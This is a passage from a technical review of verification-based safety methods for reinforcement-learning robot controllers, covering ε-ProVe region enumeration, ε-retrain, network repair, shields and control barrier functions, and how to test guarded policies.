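A box can pass this test and still contain violations. If the network breaks the rule on more than 0.5% of a box, the chance that 3,500 random inputs all miss the violations is less than 0.995³⁵⁰⁰, or about one in 40 million. With 10,000 boxes, the chance that even one such box passes is well below 0.1%. This gives 99.9% confidence that the network follows the rule on at least 99.5% of every box on the safe list.

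For ACAS Xu network 2.1 and property 2, ε-ProVe took 27 seconds to list 2,462 safe boxes, which cover 97.47% of the precondition. The safe rate estimated from a million random samples is 99.25%, so the list leaves out some safe inputs. On a navigation network with 22 inputs, ε-ProVe took 61 seconds, and its safe boxes cover 64.72% of the precondition, compared with a sampled safe rate of 67.59%.

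The undecided boxes lie along the borders between safe and unsafe behaviour, so many of them contain violations. A guard that checks only for inputs in the unsafe boxes will miss these violations, so a guard should treat every input outside the safe list as potentially unsafe.

The safe list also needs caution, especially when the violation rate is low. Network 2.1 breaks the rule on about 0.75% of the precondition. The guarantee allows 0.5% of the volume on its safe list to be unsafe, which is 0.49% of the precondition and almost two thirds of all violations. The real share is probably much smaller.

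Marzari and colleagues also prove that the safe list covers most of the safe inputs if those inputs form large enough regions. The proof requires the smallest box to be a larger share of the precondition than the 0.5% tolerance. In their experiments, the tool could halve a box up to 18 times, so the smallest box could be about 0.0004% of the precondition. Meeting the condition with boxes that small would take about four million samples per box instead of 3,500. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee the coverage they report from their experiments.

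### Retraining where the policy failed

Marzari's thesis gives retraining on unsafe areas as one reason for wanting to list them. The retraining method in the same thesis does not use such a list, however. Marzari, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain*, collect the areas from mistakes that the policy makes during training. (Their ε is a probability and has nothing to do with the box size in ε-ProVe.)

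Training episodes usually start from random states, so a robot that crashes in an awkward corner may not see a similar corner again for a long time. ε-retrain returns the robot to such places more often. When the robot breaks the rule, the method draws a small box, called a retrain area, around the state one step earlier. Each new episode starts in one of these areas with probability ε, and in a random state otherwise. This probability falls as training continues, so that the robot does not practise only the hard cases.

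Like CROP in the previous section, the method merges similar boxes, but it uses them to choose where the robot practises rather than to set a penalty. Its similarity test is also simpler. Two boxes are similar if, for every input, the lower ends of their intervals differ by no more than a threshold, and so do the upper ends. With a threshold of 0.1, the intervals [0.03, 0.08] and [0.10, 0.15] are close enough to merge because both ends differ by 0.07.

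The method needs a simulator that can restart from a chosen situation. This would make it difficult to retrain on regions from ε-ProVe, because a box of laser readings may not match any position in a real room. A retrain area does surround a state that occurred, though nearby states are not always dangerous. In a power grid, a small change can produce quite different behaviour, so the researchers stored exact states there instead of boxes.

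#### The theoretical claim

The theory behind ε-retrain comes from Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), an algorithm related to PPO. Before each update, TRPO predicts how much reward the new policy will earn, using states that the old policy visited. The prediction can be wrong because the new policy will visit different states. The possible error grows with the size of the policy change and with *k*, the largest advantage of any action. An action's advantage measures how much better or worse it is than the policy's usual choice.

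With mixed starting points, the possible error is proportional to

*(1 − ε)k + εk′*

where *k′* is the largest advantage in runs that start from retrain areas. Since *k′* is at most *k*, this expression is never larger than *k*. If *k* is 10, *k′* is 6 and ε is 0.5, it equals 8, so the limit on the error is 20% tighter than with ordinary starts.

This claim concerns the average reward over the mixed starting points, not violations. That average could rise while the reward from ordinary starts falls. Marzari and colleagues add that most practical deep reinforcement learning algorithms do not satisfy the assumptions behind such bounds. The case for ε-retrain therefore depends on the experiments.

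#### Four tasks and 1,600 training runs

The researchers tested ε-retrain on two simulated running robots with speed limits (Hopper and HalfCheetah), a power grid that must avoid overloads, and a robot navigating among obstacles. They trained PPO, TRPO and a Lagrangian version of each, with and without ε-retrain. They ran each combination 50 times on each task, compared with the three to ten runs they describe as typical.

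Without a cost limit, ε-retrain reduced speed-limit violations and grid overloads. In navigation, it reduced collisions for PPO, but TRPO ended with the same average cost with or without it. The next table shows the share of training steps on which the Lagrangian algorithms' policies violated their cost limit.

| Task | L-PPO | L-PPO with ε-retrain | L-TRPO | L-TRPO with ε-retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
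| Hopper | 57% | 4% | 51% | 25% |
| HalfCheetah | 33% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| Power grid | 44% | 59% | 58% | 79% |
| Navigation | 46% | 44% | 64% | 56% |

The improvement is large for the running robots and small for navigation. In the power grid, restarting from unstable situations led to more violations during training, though the policies eventually managed the grid better than the ordinary Lagrangian ones. All the methods met their limits by the end of training. For the running robots, the ordinary Lagrangian policies finished with higher rewards, so ε-retrain is mainly useful there if violations during training matter.

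Marzari and colleagues also computed violation rates for the navigation policies in three retrain areas. Each cell gives the average rate without ε-retrain, then with it.

| Algorithm | Area 1 | Area 2 | Area 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.012% → 0.007% | 0.017% → 0.011% | 0.59% → 0.22% |
| TRPO | 0.015% → 0.014% | 0.69% → 0.67% | 0.8% → 1% |
| L-PPO | 0.013% → 0.006% | 0.05% → 0% | 0.1% → 0.012% |
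| L-TRPO | 0.00005% → 0.0004% | 0.012% → 0.007% | 0.58% → 0.46% |

The violation rate is lower with ε-retrain in ten of the twelve comparisons. However, the three areas come from the ε-retrain policies' training, so these policies had trained in similar situations. Areas that neither group had trained in would be a fairer test. The paper gives no measure of spread for these rates, and most of the differences are a small fraction of a percentage point.

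The arrows also compare policies from separate training runs, so they do not show what happens when a designer takes a finished policy, finds its unsafe regions and trains it further. That experiment would test more directly whether enumerating unsafe regions helps with retraining.

### Repairing a trained network

Retraining can change a policy's decisions anywhere, including where they were already safe. Repair methods try to correct particular decisions and leave the rest of the network unchanged. A verifier identifies the inputs or regions where the output must change, and the repair method turns these into constraints that the edited network must satisfy. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) cites Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) among the methods that give formal guarantees for such repairs.

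Suppose a network scores "right" at 3.0 and "left" at 2.0 on an input where turning right is forbidden. Each score is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, so requiring left to beat right by at least 0.1 on this input gives a linear inequality in the last layer's weights. A solver can take one inequality for each bad decision and look for the smallest change to the weights that satisfies them all. NNrepair, a tool described in *Prophecy* (2025), infers correct behaviour from the network itself, then also passes its repair constraints to an off-the-shelf solver.

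An easy way to correct the decision in this example is to add 1.1 to the score for "left" on every input. The robot then turns left at this input, but also wherever "left" had trailed the best score by less than 1.1. Some of those inputs may have an obstacle on the left. A designer should therefore measure three things after a repair:

- **Remaining violations** of the repaired property, using a verifier or new samples. The inputs used for the repair are not a fair test.
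- **New violations**, both of the same property and of all the others.
- **Lost performance**, such as a lower success rate in new runs.

The violation rates before and after the repair show only the net change in mistakes. Suppose the policy breaks the rule on 5,000 of 100,000 sampled inputs before the repair and on 1,000 of the same inputs afterwards. The repair may have corrected 4,000 decisions and spoiled none, or corrected 4,400 and spoiled 400. Comparing the two networks' decisions on each input shows which happened.

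Repair studies rarely report such rates, since they usually aim for a verdict that the repaired network satisfies its specification.

#### When the mistake happened earlier

Correcting a policy's last decision before a collision may be too late to prevent it. Kresse and colleagues give the example of a car already travelling too fast to stop before it reaches an obstacle. The decision that needs repair came earlier, when the car could still have slowed down, even though that decision may not have broken any rule about nearby obstacles.

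The ReachECO method computes all the states the system could reach from a set of starting states, one step at a time. When some of these states lead to a failure at the next step, it searches for a different action in those states. If no action helps, it goes back one step and searches for an action that keeps the system safe for two steps, then for three, and so on. After each repair, it recomputes the reachable states from the earliest step affected, because a different action leads to different states later.

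The repairs are easy to contain because the controller divides the inputs into a finite number of cells and chooses one action for each. It can be written exactly as a circuit of lookup tables, so a patch can change the action in one cell without affecting the others. An ordinary neural network doesn't store a separate action for each cell, so changing one weight usually affects many inputs.

Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends and that any controller it certifies is safe from the given starting states for the given number of steps. They report successful repairs on the ACC, Docking2D and Car2D control benchmarks. Like other methods that verify whole runs, ReachECO needs a model of how the system moves. It can also return "unknown", because it overestimates the set of reachable states and may not find a repair that exists.

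Most other methods for repairing whole runs instead fine-tune the network on its failures and verify it afterwards. Kresse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning does not guarantee that the process will make progress or ever finish. Each round can introduce new failures that require another round.

### Guarding the policy while it runs

A guard leaves the network unchanged and intervenes when the policy is about to do something unsafe. In 2021, Corsi and colleagues proposed a simple version for their robot arm. Before each movement, a program searches the list of unsafe boxes from ProVe for one that contains the current input. Each 2-degree movement takes the arm about 0.01 seconds. At the low violation rates of their trained policies, a full search always took less time than that, so the arm would not have to wait. At a violation rate of about 12%, a full search took about 1.02 seconds,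 roughly as long as 100 movements.

A list with more boxes takes longer to search, so search time depends more on the number of boxes than on the violation rate. One large unsafe region might need only a few boxes, while scattered regions with the same total volume could need thousands.

For rules about single decisions, however, a guard does not need the list of unsafe regions. It can check whether the input meets the rule's precondition and whether the rule forbids the action the network chose. This takes a few comparisons, whatever the violation rate. The list is more useful when checking an action takes a lot of computation, or when the robot should keep away from an unsafe region before reaching it. The next two methods cover these cases.

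#### A shield that is switched on only where needed

A shield checks the policy's actions against a logical specification and replaces any action that violates it. The specification can cover several steps, and checking it may take much longer than running the network. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) saves time by switching the shield off in regions where the policy is provably safe.

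They first use ε-ProVe to divide the inputs into boxes. A verifier then checks every box on the safe list and moves any with a violation to the unsafe list, which removes the 0.5% uncertainty described above. Since the unsafe list can contain about 60,000 boxes, the method merges boxes into larger clusters that are quicker to search. A cluster may include some safe inputs, but the only effect is that the shield is sometimes on when it does not need to be.

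They tested the method on two tasks: Particle World, where an agent moves around a simple two-dimensional space, and robot navigation without a map. For each task, they trained more than 250 policies and kept the five that performed best. The table gives the averages of those five policies' individual results. A time of 35× means an episode took 35 times as much computing time as without a shield.

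| Task | Time with full shield | Time with guided shield | Share of steps with guided shield on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 35× | 15× | 35% |
| Navigation | 4.6× | 2.4× | 24% |

The guided shield roughly halves the computing time, but it is still slow in Particle World. Whether a robot can run it fast enough depends on how often the robot must make a decision. Preparation for Particle World also took the verifier 1.4 to 2.3 hours per policy on a computing cluster, though a designer has to do this only once for each network.

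The five Particle World policies had collision rates between 0.21% and 0.62% without a shield, and no collisions with the full shield. Corsi and colleagues give no separate collision counts for the guided shield. Its safety depends on a proof that the policy has no violations where the shield is off. In navigation, they skipped the verifier to save time, so they lack this proof, and the shield may be off in boxes where up to 0.5% of the inputs are violations.

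In Particle World, the full shield replaced 5% to 11% of the actions, while the guided shield was on for 29% to 45% of the steps. The guided shield was therefore still on for many steps that didn't need it. Tighter clusters could reduce that number further, but they would also mean more boxes to search, which is what made the 2021 lookup slow.

#### Keeping a distance from unsafe regions

A shield often replaces an action at the last moment. A control barrier function slows the robot's approach to danger earlier. It is a function *h* of the robot's state that is positive in the safe set and zero at its edge. At every moment, the controller must satisfy

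*rate of change of h ≥ −αh*

where α is a positive constant in the simplest case. If α is 1 per second and *h* is 0.5, then *h* may fall by at most 0.5 per second. As the robot nears the edge, *h* approaches zero and the permitted rate does too.

In *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*, Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025) build a control barrier function from unsafe regions. They record the states that led to collisions in training, write a safety property for the neighbourhood of each, and use ε-ProVe to list the unsafe parts of those neighbourhoods. When the robot runs, an optimiser searches for the smallest change to the policy's forward and turning speeds that satisfies the barrier function's inequality, and leaves the speeds unchanged if they already satisfy it.

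On a physical TurtleBot3, the researchers tested three policies trained with L-PPO. The barrier function raised the average success rate from 72.7% to 100% and cut the collision rate from 24.9% to zero. In simulation, all the guarded policies completed 100 runs without a collision, on both the TurtleBot and an aquatic drone, and had higher success rates than they did without the barrier function. The barrier function also freed robots that had become stuck, because the unsafe regions include places where a policy makes the robot almost stop moving.

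The physical tests had no collisions in ten runs. If ten is the total across all three policies, the true collision rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If each policy had ten runs, the upper limit is about 10%. For 100 simulated runs, it is about 3%. These results are encouraging, but they do not justify the paper's statement that the framework "guarantees" safe navigation.

The mathematical argument also has a gap. A barrier function works only if the robot always has some command that keeps it in the safe set. Marzari and colleagues argue from their set's geometric properties that it is suitable, but they don't show that such a command exists at every point. A wheeled robot that can stop almost at once may always have one, but a boat that keeps drifting after its motors stop may not, like the car travelling too fast to brake.

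The experiments also do not show how much the list of unsafe regions contributes, because they compare policies with and without the barrier function but do not test a barrier function based on the laser alone. The barrier function depends on the distance to obstacles that the laser detects, which can be measured without the list. The unsafe regions only adjust the required distance. In the printed formula, that distance grows as the robot moves away from the centre of an unsafe region. One would expect it to shrink, so the formula may contain an error. The paper does not report the extra computing time.

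### Testing the guarded policy

A designer cannot assess a guarded robot from the violation rate of its network. The guard does not change the network, so this rate stays the same even if the guard blocks every violation. The violation rate of the network and guard together should be zero on the guarded property, in which case it cannot help the designer choose between two guarded policies.

The guard also changes which states the robot encounters. Suppose a policy turns right and hits a wall, which ends the run. If a guard blocks the turn, the robot drives on for a moment, and then the policy outputs another right turn because the target is on that side. This could repeat until time runs out, so the robot would have no collisions but never reach the target. It may encounter hundreds of violating inputs in that run, compared with one without the guard.

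Even a few interventions can take a policy far from its usual states. If a shield replaces 8% of the actions in a run of 200 steps, the policy has to continue 16 times from a state that its own action did not produce. Such states may have been rare in its training if it trained without the shield. The replacement action can also be a poor one. Corsi and colleagues note that their shield picks a safe action but not necessarily the best one. The action is also safe only with respect to the hazards in the specification. A robot that avoids a wall by backing away could roll down a staircase that no property covers.

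The tests should therefore use the whole system, with the guard switched on and running on the robot's own computer. Besides collisions and successes, the designer should record how often the guard intervenes, how many runs end in a loop, and the longest delay before an action. The unguarded policy's violation rate is a poor substitute for these measurements. In the shielding study, larger unsafe regions did not necessarily lead to more interventions. The guided shield was active for 1.3% to 61.7% of steps across the five navigation policies, although all five were among the best performers without a shield.

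After any further training, the designer has to repeat part of this work because the unsafe regions can move, as they did in Jumping World. A guided shield that uses an old list of unsafe regions could be off where the new policy is unsafe. A full shield avoids this risk by checking every action, but it takes more computing time.
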